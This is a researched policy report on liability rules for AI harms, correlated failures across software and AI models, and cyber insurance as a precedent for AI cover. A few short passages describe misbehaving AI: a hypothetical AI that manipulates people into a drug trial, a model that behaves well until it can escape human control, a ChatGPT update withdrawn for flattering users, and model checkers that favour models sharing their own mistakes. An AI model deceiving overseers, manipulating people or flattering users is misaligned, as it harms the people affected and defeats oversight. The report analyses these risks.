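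In the United States, claims over harm from AI rest mainly on state tort law, which covers injuries and accidents. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has stopped AI developers and users from arguing in their defence that the system acted autonomously. The frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois leave enforcement of developers' safety duties to state officials, and the fines don't compensate victims. Two Senate bills from 2025 would change who can sue. The AI LEAD Act would let people sue developers under a federal product liability rule, while the RISE Act would protect developers who publish technical details of their models from some lawsuits over professionals' use of AI.

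The leading injury cases concern chatbots. In 2024, Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. A federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that she could bring product liability claims over the app's design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design had caused the boy's death. In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide. In December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced the delusions of the son who killed her. The Adams case is the clearest example of an external cost of the three, because the claim is for harm to someone other than the user.

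In 2025 Anthropic agreed to a much larger payment, $1.5 billion, to settle authors' copyright claims that it had downloaded pirated books. This came to about $3,000 for each of some 500,000 works. American copyright law lets a court award damages within a set range for each work, so authors don't have to prove how much they lost. Most breach victims can't claim damages under a similar rule.

### Weil's punitive damages for near misses

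In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Weil argues that negligence law would fail to address much of the danger from AI. Weil points out that after a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk to others. It would similarly ask whether a developer had run the usual tests, not whether it should have released the model at all. If a criminal got past the safeguards and used the model for a large scam, the developer would probably escape liability, even if it had known the safeguards were likely to fail. Weil therefore wants courts to treat frontier AI development as abnormally dangerous, like blasting or keeping a tiger, and apply strict liability.

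In its 2024 comments on a California bill, Anthropic suggested a narrower rule, under which developers would be liable for an actual catastrophe if they had fallen short of best practice and this had contributed to the harm. Weil replied that even the best practice known might not be good enough, and that the worst catastrophes would cost more than a developer and its insurers could pay.

Weil's solution is punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation to punish and deter. Courts normally reserve them for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil would also apply them to near misses, meaning harms that are small enough to compensate but reveal a risk of uninsurable catastrophe. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial can't find enough volunteers, so it manipulates people into joining, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. The people responsible would pay for these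 injuries and also for the risk that such a system could have done something far worse.

### Friedman's shared liability

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that frontier developers cover the liabilities that a bankrupt competitor can't pay. He bases this on the state funds through which American insurers cover an insolvent competitor's claims. Riskier developers would pay larger shares, according to a formula that might include computing power, model size and revenue from AI. Friedman expects developers to respond by monitoring each other, agreeing on safety practices and audits, and sharing safety tools.

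### One catastrophe under different rules

We can compare these rules using the invented safety curve from the single-developer example. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the developer that caused it could pay $50 billion, and each of its four rivals could pay $100 billion. Suppose also that courts would accept $100 million of safety spending as reasonable care.

| Rule | Loss that affects the decision | Safety spending | Remaining chance of catastrophe |
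|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | None, once the developer meets the standard | $100 million | 1% |
| Strict liability | $50 billion | $216 million | 0.63% |
| Shared liability, if all five developers agree | $450 billion | $849 million | 0.21% |
| Punitive damages, 10 near misses per catastrophe | $550 billion | $949 million | 0.19% |
| Punitive damages, 1,000 near misses per catastrophe | $1 trillion | $1,314 million | 0.14% |

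Under negligence, the developer spends exactly $100 million, because spending less would expose it to a $50 billion loss and spending more wouldn't reduce its liability. Strict liability gives it a reason to spend more, but only to avoid damages it could pay. This limit is known as the judgment-proof problem.

Shared liability doesn't directly change the developer's incentive, because the developer loses $50 billion either way. But its rivals now face a 0.63 per cent chance of losing $400 billion between them, an expected loss of about $2.5 billion. They would gain by paying or pressing the developer to take more care. If all five firms agreed on the spending that was best for them jointly, they would choose $849 million. If only one rival struck a deal with the developer, the two would choose $448 million, because they would ignore the other three rivals' losses.

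A court can award punitive damages for near misses to make up for the $950 billion that the developer couldn't pay after a catastrophe. If 1,000 near misses are likely for every catastrophe, and safety spending reduces both in proportion, the court can charge $950 million for each near miss. With only 10 near misses per catastrophe, the charge would have to be $95 billion, almost twice what the developer has. Weil uses the same two ratios and concludes that punitive damages probably wouldn't deter the most extreme risks at the 10-to-1 ratio.

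### Where the proposals could fail

Weil's plan requires courts to estimate the size and probability of a catastrophe that didn't happen. The US Supreme Court has also said that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. If a near miss did $10 million of damage, the charge in the example would be 95 times the compensation, though courts can consider the harm the conduct might have caused. The most dangerous systems might not produce near misses. Weil accepts that an AI that understood its situation could behave well until it had a chance to escape human control, and says that government approval before release may be necessary if warnings are unlikely.

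Friedman's suggested formula measures a developer's size better than how careful it is. A developer could lower its share by training smaller models but not by testing them more thoroughly, so a large, careful developer might owe more than a small, reckless one. Moral hazard is another danger, because rivals would help pay for a developer's catastrophe. Friedman's main answer is to make the developer spend everything it has before the others contribute. But he also suggests that an earlier trigger might be better if bankruptcy would interrupt important safety work or let a less scrupulous company buy the assets. In the example, if the others took over payment after the first $20 billion, the developer would cut its safety spending from $216 million to $100 million. Friedman would counter this by making the developer repay the others over time, among other measures.

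American nuclear operators have a related arrangement. If an accident costs more than the responsible operator's insurance covers, all the operators must contribute, up to a limit. They also inspect each other's plants through an industry body set up after the Three Mile Island accident, which gives some support to Friedman's idea of mutual monitoring. But a strict federal regulator also oversees the plants, so shared liability may not be the reason the operators monitor each other.

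Both proposals depend on first establishing that a particular developer is liable. Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but not the need to trace the harm to one model. A criminal might have used several models, or a modified copy of one whose weights were public. The European presumptions would help with technical evidence that the developer controls, but not with identifying the right developer. *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) adds that some causal chains are too long for any court to impose liability. If one developer publishes methods that help its rivals catch up, and the leader responds by taking less care, no court would hold the developer that published the methods responsible for the resulting accident.

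Another objection is that courts act only after someone has been hurt, though this matters less if developers take precautions because they expect to pay. But Ball argues that managers tend to ignore extreme risks instead of paying to reduce them, so liability alone is a weak deterrent to catastrophe. The calculations above assume that the developer accurately weighs a 1 per cent chance of ruin, so to the extent that Ball is right, they overstate the effect of every rule in the table. Insurers could make the risk harder to ignore by charging for it every year, although the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cyber-security scholar Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers would make AI safer.

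Weil also concedes that liability gives developers little incentive to fund research that rivals can copy, and recommends prizes and subsidies for it. Shared liability would help somewhat, because a developer that gave away a better safety method would be less likely to have to pay for a rival's catastrophe.

The threat of lawsuits can also discourage companies from recording what went wrong. Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods reported in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023) that lawyers often told the experts investigating a breach not to write a final report, in case it helped the other side in court. A developer facing punitive damages for near misses would have even more reason to hide what happened. A safer version of Weil's plan would impose smaller damages for near misses that developers reported promptly and larger ones for those they concealed. It would also require developers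 to keep records of what their agents did, because courts can't order a company to hand over documents that nobody wrote.

Finally, liability could deter useful products. Ball notes that innovative technologies, such as COVID vaccines and SpaceX's rockets, have often had protection from lawsuits. Weil replies that if AI's benefits exceed its risks, developers and their customers should be willing to cover the damages. This assumes that they receive most of the benefits. Suppose a model brings society $10 billion in benefits and causes $3 billion in harm, but the developer and its customers receive only $2 billion of the benefits. Full liability would keep the model off the market, although society would be $7 billion better off with it.

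In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, whose abstract Robinette published, the law professor Mark Geistfeld argues that strict liability for ordinary injuries from commercial AI could leave the people it was meant to protect worse off overall, even if it made products safer. Most victims already have health or other insurance. Strict liability would make companies buy insurance for many of the same injuries, and customers would pay for it through higher prices. This is a good reason for caution about applying strict liability to every AI product, but the argument is weaker for a catastrophe that far exceeds victims' own insurance, or for an attack on a company that never bought the developer's product.

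Ball prefers to let companies divide ordinary risks by contract, with AI systems negotiating the terms. He accepts that this wouldn't be enough for catastrophes, and suggests combining it with technical standards or collective insurance. He also considers protecting developers from lawsuits if they follow recognised best practices, much as Ohio did for data breaches. For frontier AI, this protection would have the same weakness as negligence, since a developer that met the standard would have no legal reason to do more. A standard that became stricter as safety methods improved would reduce the problem, provided developers didn't write it.

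## Measurements of shared failure in software and AI models

A single flaw can harm thousands of organisations at once if they all use the same product. Computer scientists call this dependence a monoculture, after the practice of planting one crop across a region. Security specialists have debated its dangers for more than twenty years, and researchers have recently begun to measure whether AI models from different developers also fail together.

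### The argument over Windows

In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued that Microsoft's dominance was itself a security risk. By one estimate, more than 97 per cent of computers ran Windows. Worms such as Nimda and Slammer spread quickly because nearly every computer they reached had the same flaws. A spare computer protects a business if the first one breaks down at random, but not if the same attack can disable both. Patches gave only partial protection, because many users delayed installing them to see whether they would break something else. Slammer struck six months after the release of a patch for the flaw it exploited.

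Geer and colleagues wanted governments to prevent any one operating system from running on more than half of the computers in a critical industry. They also wanted Microsoft to publish how its products connected to others, so that customers could leave more easily. The trade association that published their report had long campaigned against Microsoft's dominance. Geer lost his job at a security consultancy after the report appeared, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

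Critics doubted that enough variety was possible. Bradner (2004) estimated that an organisation using ten unrelated operating systems would expose only about a tenth of its machines to any one flaw, but would struggle to find more than three such systems. Schneier, who had co-written the 2003 report, concluded that it had downplayed the cost of diversity. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he argued that one system set up by experts is far safer than two set up by people who know each less well.

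Schneier also pointed out that an attacker can enter a mixed network through any of its parts. Suppose each of two operating systems has an independent 10 per cent chance of a serious hole. A network that uses only one has a 10 per cent chance of an intrusion, which could reach every machine. A network that uses both has a 19 per cent chance of an intrusion somewhere, but only a 1 per cent chance that attackers can reach everything. Diversity therefore suits an organisation that mainly fears a total shutdown, but is worse for one that keeps the same secrets on every machine.

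The Cornell computer scientists Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, asked how attackers would respond to each defence. Birman's lecture slides, *Dangers of Consolidation*, distinguish three kinds of attack:

- Configuration attacks exploit a mistake by whoever set up the computer. A monoculture helps here, because experts can work out safe settings once and copy them everywhere.
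- Technology attacks exploit a flaw in the program. Diversity helps here, because another program may not have the same flaw.
- Trust attacks exploit a computer's willingness to believe another computer or user. Different software doesn't help if it trusts the same impostor.

Birman and Schneider recommended a monoculture with automated diversity, in which each copy of a program is scrambled slightly differently so that an attack that works on one copy fails on another. This costs much less than running several systems. Microsoft had announced such a feature for Windows Vista in 2006, which Geer took as vindication.

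### Flaws that different programs share

Later measurements suggest that diversity does work against technology attacks. Jin Han, Debin Gao and Robert Deng examined more than 6,000 software flaws published in 2007. Nearly all the affected applications had a substitute, and most of the substitutes either lacked the flaw or needed different attack code. In 2011, Miguel Garcia and colleagues looked for flaws shared among 11 operating systems, using about 15 years of records from the US government's database of software flaws. After excluding flaws in applications and flaws that an attacker couldn't use remotely, they found that more than half of the 55 pairs of systems shared at most one flaw.

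These studies count only published flaws. Systems descended from the same code shared more of them. Different operating systems can also run the same component. In December 2021, a flaw in Log4j, a free program that records what software does, exposed computers that had little else in common.

### CrowdStrike

The costliest recent example of shared failure was caused by a software update, not an attacker. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike updated Falcon, its program that watches computers for signs of intrusion. The update made Falcon look for a 21st item in a list of 20. Falcon read past the end of the list, and because it runs in the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed. Many machines crashed again whenever they restarted, so someone had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, and Delta later sued the company over it.

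Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. Parametrix, a company that models the cost of outages for insurers, put the direct loss to Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft at $5.4 billion. It expected insurance to cover only 10 to 20 per cent of this. The loss estimate came from a model, not a count of actual losses, and it left out smaller businesses and most foreign ones.

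Customers had bought Falcon to prevent attacks, and the damage came through the channel they trusted for protection. Automated diversity wouldn't have helped, because every scrambled copy would have received the same bad instruction. Using different operating systems did help, since Macs and Linux machines that ran Falcon kept working. A limit on market share could easily have missed the danger, because Falcon ran on a tiny fraction of the world's computers, though many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks.

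### What correlation does to the total loss

Suppose 1,000 firms each face a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million this year. On average they lose $10 million in total, whether they fail separately or together. Correlation between their failures changes how widely the total varies around that average, as measured by the standard deviation. If p is the chance of failure, n the number of firms and ρ the correlation between any two firms' failures, the standard deviation in millions of dollars is √(np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ)).

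| Correlation between any two firms | Average total loss | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | $10 million | $3 million |
| 0.01 | $10 million | $10 million |
| 0.1 | $10 million | $32 million |
| 1 (all fail together) | $10 million | $99 million |

Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to detect in any pair of firms, more than triples the standard deviation of total losses. The chance of losing more than $25 million in a year is below 1 in 50,000 if failures are independent, but there is a 1 in 100 chance of losing $1 billion if all the firms fail together. Insurers try to avoid such losses for this reason.

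A risk-neutral firm wouldn't care about this difference, because its own expected loss is $10,000 in every row, but society has reason to care. When one hospital's computers fail, ambulances can go to another, but not if every hospital in the city has the same problem. Popular products also attract more attackers and spread infections faster. Freedom to Tinker (2004) called this extra risk the "monoculture penalty". A buyer who chooses the most popular product accepts its own penalty but ignores how much its choice increases the penalty for everyone else. This is an external cost, like the harm from a badly protected home computer.

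### Reliance on a few AI providers

Businesses buy most of their AI from very few companies. Menlo Ventures estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40 per cent of what businesses spent on language models, OpenAI 27 per cent and Google 21 per cent. The market has grown and changed since, and Menlo, as an investor in Anthropic, has an interest in its success. Spending is also only a rough guide to dependence, because a hospital may use a cheap model for its most urgent work.

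AI services that seem separate can also depend on the same supplier. In October 2025, a fault in one group of Amazon's data centres took the AI search company Perplexity offline, along with many unrelated services.

### When a better algorithm makes everyone worse off

A monoculture can do harm even if no system fails. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that ranks them slightly more accurately. If both use the algorithm, they get the same ranking. The firms hire in a random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available.

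An example with invented figures shows the problem. Three candidates are worth $100,000, $50,000 and nothing to whichever firm hires them. A firm's own interviewers rank them correctly half the time and otherwise at random. The algorithm ranks them correctly 53 per cent of the time. A firm can then expect the following value from its hire:

| | Rival uses its own interviewers | Rival uses the algorithm |
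|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own interviewers | $63,540 | $63,100 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | $64,730 | $63,250 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But when both use it, each gets about $290 less than if both had kept their interviewers. The firm that hires second has to take the next name on a ranking that may be wrong, instead of getting a fresh opinion from its own interviewers.

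The loss in this example is less than half a per cent, and it disappears if the algorithm is right more than about 54 per cent of the time. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the greatest possible loss in a related hiring market and concludes that it doesn't seem to be a grave risk. Raghavan has also become less worried. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) finds that some common objections to monoculture fail and the rest aren't decisive. These arguments are about hiring and lending, where a bad decision does limited harm, so they offer little reassurance about catastrophes.

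### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether using different models gives a variety of judgements. Using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, they measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On the first, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with three wrong options each. Models choosing among those at random would agree a third of the time, but the average pair agreed 60 per cent of the time. On the second, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the average pair agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent expected by chance.

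Models from the same company, or built on the same base model, agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. When a model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same answer 99.9 per cent of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

They also had 20 models rate real résumés, then simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently, only 0.3 per cent would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job.

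*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how much more often models agree than their accuracy alone would predict. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time would agree on about 81 per cent of four-option questions if their answers were independent. The score is the agreement above that level divided by the maximum possible. If the two models agree on 91 per cent of questions, the score is 10 points out of a possible 19, or about 0.5. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. They found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

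Developers increasingly use one model to check another, so dangers could go undetected if both models make the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' answers without showing them the solutions. Each gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

### Shared blind spots or hard questions?

Two models may fail the same question simply because it is hard. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used, but allowed some questions to be harder, and some wrong answers more tempting, than others. Most of the excess agreement between models disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

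But Jo and colleagues couldn't conclude that the models were independent, because they had to infer how hard each question was from how many models got it wrong. If all the models share a weakness, the questions that expose it will look hard, and the analysis will miss the shared failure. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed unrelated, but the similarities among them reappeared as they added models from other companies. The data can't show which explanation is right.

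The right remedy depends on why models fail together, although the reason makes no difference to a hospital that relies on several of them. Adding more varied models might help if the current ones learned the same misconception from the same training data, but it won't help if the question is hard for any model.

Studies of newer models also find shared failures. Chen (2026, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 models failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2 per cent. Chen had expected about 2 per cent, based on how often pairs of models failed together. Because only 17 problems defeated every model, the true rate could be from 3 to 8 per cent. Some of the 17 may also reflect errors in the answer key or the marking.

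When 52 models answered 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one was right every time. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 such questions, all the models failed on the same 10. People mostly use AI models without giving them answer options, so multiple-choice tests may understate how often all the models fail on the same question.

Chen also explains why low correlation between pairs of models is weak reassurance. Suppose three models each fail half the time, and any two fail together a quarter of the time, as independent models would. The three might never all fail at once, or they might do so a quarter of the time, and the figures for pairs would be the same. Someone worried about a rare catastrophe needs to know how often every safeguard fails at once, which pairwise comparisons cannot show.

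These studies mostly use exam questions, which have agreed answers, and none measures dangerous behaviour directly. But attacks that get past one model's safeguards often work on other developers' models, which suggests that some safety weaknesses are shared too.

### Using several providers

A business that can switch to a second provider is protected if the first has an outage, and it can compare their answers. But if every customer has the same plan, the second provider may be overwhelmed. By Menlo's figures, if all of Anthropic's customers moved to OpenAI and Google, demand there would rise by more than 80 per cent. Each extra provider that holds a company's data is also another place someone could steal it from, as Schneier said of mixed networks.

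Voting among several models works less well when they make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84 per cent of the time, while the best model alone was right 90.5 per cent of the time. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98 per cent of the questions, but the models that were wrong tended to choose the same wrong answer and outvote the correct one. Voting can help more when the models are about equally good. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which voting among three AI-written versions of a program cut average failures from 387 to 131. In another experiment, combining models helped less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent.

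Using different kinds of models may reduce shared errors more than using models from more companies. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), models judged which of two answers was better. Their errors had a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's own models, but only 0.07 between a leading model and one with publicly available weights.

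Suppose that two checkers each miss 10 per cent of dangerous answers. If their mistakes were independent, 1 per cent of dangerous answers would get past both. With a correlation of 0.42 between their mistakes, the share would be 4.8 per cent. Replacing one checker with another that misses 20 per cent, but whose mistakes have a correlation of only 0.07 with the remaining checker's, would reduce the share to 2.8 per cent.

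### Staged updates and open models

A company that sends an update to 1 per cent of its customers first can stop a faulty one before it reaches the other 99 per cent. If CrowdStrike had done this and noticed the fault in time, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike has since started to release such updates in stages. The drawback is that customers who get an update last wait longer for protection against new attacks, much like the users who were slow to install the patch against Slammer.

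Releasing an update in stages works only if the first customers can tell that something is wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT and began to withdraw the update three days later because the model was flattering users and endorsing harmful ideas. OpenAI had first tested the update on a small number of users, and they had liked it. A model that gives subtly worse advice, or helps an attacker in rare cases, could pass through every stage because these faults are harder to notice than a crash, which is obvious within minutes.

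An organisation that runs an open model on its own computers can keep using a version it has tested and won't be affected by a provider's outage, but it must fix the model's flaws itself. Open models are also often derived from the same few base models and can inherit their weaknesses, so a long list of open models may be less varied than it looks.

### Why more producers might not help

Breaking up a monoculture usually means having more producers. With more developers, fewer customers would depend on any one of them, but most race models predict that developers would also take less care. The benefit may be small, because new companies tend to train on the same public text, learn from the outputs of existing models and aim for high scores on the same tests. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes a study in which nine models from several companies made broadly the same coding errors.

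Independence increases the risk when one failure is enough to cause the harm. In the earlier example of five developers that each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined chance is 4.9 per cent if they fail independently, but would be 1 per cent if they always failed together. Independence is valuable when the harm comes from everything failing at once, as in an outage, or from every checker overlooking the same fault.

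A government could therefore encourage variety among the models that check and defend systems without adding competitors at the frontier. It could require outside evaluators to use a different kind of model from the one they are testing, and to have people check a sample of the answers that all the models agree on.

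## The record of cyber insurance and the market for AI cover

If one faulty update disables a thousand businesses, each counts only its own loss, but an insurer that covers them all pays for every one. This gives the insurer a reason to look for shared flaws that no single customer would pay to find. Its annual premium also makes the risk of a disaster harder for managers to forget. But insurance creates moral hazard, because a company that has passed its losses to an insurer has less to fear from an accident. Cyber insurance, which dates from the late 1990s, is the closest test of whether these benefits outweigh the moral hazard.

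### The hope of 2012

In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts to Washington to discuss how to help the cyber insurance market grow. According to *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025), officials hoped that insurers would spread good security the way fire insurers had spread smoke detectors and sprinklers. Insurers would learn from claims which precautions worked and give discounts to customers who adopted them. They could also update their requirements at each policy renewal, whereas a new regulation might take years.

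But insurers designed their early policies mainly to pay for lawsuits over data breaches. In a 2015 survey by the Ponemon Institute, the average breach cost a company $1.07 million in legal expenses, compared with $990,000 for detecting and investigating it and $170,000 for notifying people. An insurer could therefore save money by helping its customers in court as well as by preventing breaches.

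### Questionnaires, ransomware and war exclusions

Insurers relied mainly on long questionnaires to find out whether a company encrypted its data, patched its software and used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. A company could truthfully answer "yes" and still have encrypted its data badly or left some old accounts unprotected. Most insurers then set the premium by the company's revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security often paid the same as before. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) adds that brokers and customers pressed insurers to keep these checks light, and an insurer that inspected customers thoroughly risked losing them to a competitor.

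Cyber insurance was profitable for some years. Insurers usually aim to pay out 40 to 60 per cent of their premiums in claims, a share known as the loss ratio. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, the loss ratio for cyber insurance was only 32.4 per cent in 2017, although the NotPetya attack that year caused about $3 billion in insured losses. Trout sees this as a sign that insurers had priced catastrophic attacks fairly well, but it is weak evidence because much of the NotPetya loss fell on ordinary property policies.

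In 2019 and 2020, a wave of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, surprised insurers. The rating agency Fitch put losses and related legal costs on standalone American cyber policies at 73 per cent of premiums in 2020, up from an average of 42 per cent over the previous five years. Insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. The broker Marsh reported that American cyber insurance prices in the last quarter of 2021 were 130 per cent higher than a year earlier. Insurers also began to refuse customers that lacked certain security controls, particularly multi-factor authentication and software that monitors computers for signs of intrusion.

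By 2024 the rating agency AM Best was reporting that prices had cooled after the earlier rises. Trout gives a typical premium of 0.05 to 0.5 per cent of the policy limit, or $500 to $5,000 a year for $1 million of cover. American cyber insurance is now a $16.6 billion business, according to *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026).

Insurers have also tried to avoid covering the largest losses. After the NotPetya attack, which Western governments blamed on Russia, the drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property insurance. Its insurers argued that the policies excluded acts of war. New Jersey courts sided with Merck, and the parties settled in January 2024, the day before the state's highest court was due to hear the case. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required standalone cyber policies to exclude the most damaging state-backed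 attacks. Many cyber insurers also exclude attacks on critical infrastructure. Insurers therefore no longer cover some of the losses they would have had the strongest reason to prevent.

### Did the required controls reduce claims?

The loss ratio fell back below 50 per cent in 2022, but this doesn't show that the new controls worked. If an insurer doubles its premiums and pays the same claims, a ratio of 73 per cent falls to 36.5 per cent without anyone becoming more secure. Ransomware gangs may also have been less active that year for reasons unrelated to the controls.

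Perhaps the best evidence comes from the broker Marsh McLennan, which in 2023 compared companies' answers to its questionnaires with their claims. Companies that had hardened their systems, for example by switching off features they didn't need, were less than a fifth as likely to have suffered an incident as those that hadn't. Multi-factor authentication made much less difference, and helped only if a company used it throughout its systems. These comparisons may exaggerate the benefit of any one control, because companies that take one precaution tend to take others. They also can't show how many companies adopted a control because an insurer demanded it.

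Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard. This is plausible, but regulators and software companies were also promoting it. Insurers often can't tell which controls work, because their claims records don't always include which ones a customer had in place when an attack succeeded. Schwarcz and Wolff blame this partly on lawyers' reluctance to put such details in writing.

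Trout (2026) reports in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that some insurers now scan customers' systems continuously, with help from the big cloud providers, instead of relying only on a yearly questionnaire. A scan can catch an exposed computer that the customer has forgotten about. But there is still little evidence that insurers have fulfilled the hope of 2012 on a large scale, by discovering which precautions work and rewarding companies for adopting them.

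### Why AI insurers might do no better

Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to have the same problems with AI. Data on losses come mostly from voluntary public reports, and companies have good reason to hide their failures. The victim and its insurer may never learn that AI was involved, for example when an attacker uses a model to find a software flaw and write the code to exploit it. The data also go out of date quickly as models change.

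Insurers would also struggle to judge a developer's precautions, because few insurers employ anyone who could and experts disagree about which safeguards work. Schwarcz and Wolff therefore expect insurers to set premiums by size and industry again. Such pricing could keep insurers solvent, but a developer couldn't lower its premium by spending more on safety. Insurers might also prefer precautions that look good in court to ones that prevent harm.

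Schwarcz and Wolff don't expect insurance to fail everywhere. Crashes involving self-driving cars are frequent and hard to hide, so insurers can learn from them. For years, a few insurers have also offered guarantees that a model will perform a narrow task to an agreed standard. For other AI risks, Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to require incident reports, audits and tests now, instead of waiting for insurers to act.

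Unlike a cyber insurer, which can't afford to send engineers to thousands of customers, an AI insurer could inspect every frontier developer if the developers allowed it, but so far they often haven't. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) describes a June 2026 analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which concluded that insurers couldn't evaluate frontier models because developers restricted access to them and the public benchmarks had become too easy.

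### When insurance might make developers safer

Trout is more hopeful, but he has a commercial interest in the subject. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which audits and insures AI products and could gain business if the law required developers to buy cover. He says he did the research before he joined, and Schwarcz was among those who commented on it. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, which Trout wrote with two of the company's founders, Dattani and Kvist, also argues for AI insurance.

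His framework compares the harm that insurers prevent with the harm that moral hazard adds. Suppose an insurer's inspections prevent ten accidents a year, but its customers become careless because they are insured and cause four more. The net regulatory effect is six fewer accidents. If inspections prevented four accidents and carelessness caused ten, society would be safer without the insurance.

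In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout first looks for reasons companies take too little care, since insurers can correct that problem only where it exists. He finds several among frontier developers: they are racing for market share, their safety research also benefits rivals, one company's accident damages the whole industry's reputation, and founders are overconfident. These causes matter mainly for catastrophes that harm outsiders.

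He then asks when insurers make a serious effort to reduce losses. They do more for a few large customers than for many small ones, and people in the industry told him that policies above about $100 million get far more attention. Mutuals, which are insurers owned by their customers, have the best record. Specialists also do well. American Nuclear Insurers, for example, employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and adjusts its premiums according to what it finds. Insurers also have more reason to reduce losses when they have no competitors, because they don't risk paying to make a customer safer and then losing that customer to another insurer.

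Under a negligence rule, an insurer can save money by winning in court, and an insurer with a monopoly might discourage research that would raise the standard of reasonable care. Trout therefore prefers strict liability for catastrophes. Weil and Arnold (2025) argue in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* that insurance won't make companies pay for the harm they cause unless the companies are liable for it. An insurer has no reason to prevent losses that outsiders can't sue over.

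The evidence for this framework is mixed but broadly favourable. In the studies Trout cites, insurance against routine pollution had little benefit or made companies less careful, while insurance against disasters such as leaking storage tanks reduced accidents. In another study, drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30 per cent safer, though they were already safer than average.

Insurers do worse when the harm is deliberate, takes decades to appear or involves fast-changing technology. AI changes fast, and misuse is deliberate. The framework therefore gives more reason to insure against accidents, such as a developer's agents attacking an outside company, than against criminal misuse.

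### A narrow mandate

Trout warns against a broad law that would make many AI companies buy modest cover for all sorts of harm. Insurers would compete on price, exclude catastrophes if they could and wait for claims data to set their prices. The largest developers would set up captives (subsidiaries that insure only their parent company), which would have little independence and no reason to do research for the whole industry.

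Trout would require only the few developers at the frontier to buy insurance, and only against specified catastrophes. Each policy would cover about $2 billion or more, without the usual exclusions for attacks on infrastructure or for chemical, biological and nuclear harm. Developers couldn't use captive insurers to meet the requirement, and the insurer would need a high financial-strength rating. Trout doubts that ordinary insurers would offer much more than $500 million. The developers could therefore form a mutual, and if they didn't, the government could make insurers provide the cover jointly, probably at a higher price.

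On the invented safety curve from the single-developer example, the insurance money alone would achieve little. A developer with $50 billion to lose spends $216 million on safety. A $2 billion policy wouldn't make it less careful about a $1 trillion catastrophe, because it would still lose everything. If the insurer knew exactly how safe the developer was and priced the policy accordingly, the developer would act as if it had $52 billion to lose. It would spend $222 million, reducing the chance of catastrophe from 0.63 to 0.62 per cent. Even a $20 billion policy, roughly the most that commercial insurers could provide, would raise spending only to $274 million.

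The premium wouldn't slow a large developer down much either. Insurers told Trout they might charge 6 to 10 per cent of the policy limit for cover of up to a few hundred million dollars. At 10 per cent, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, about what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure every four days in the first half of 2026.

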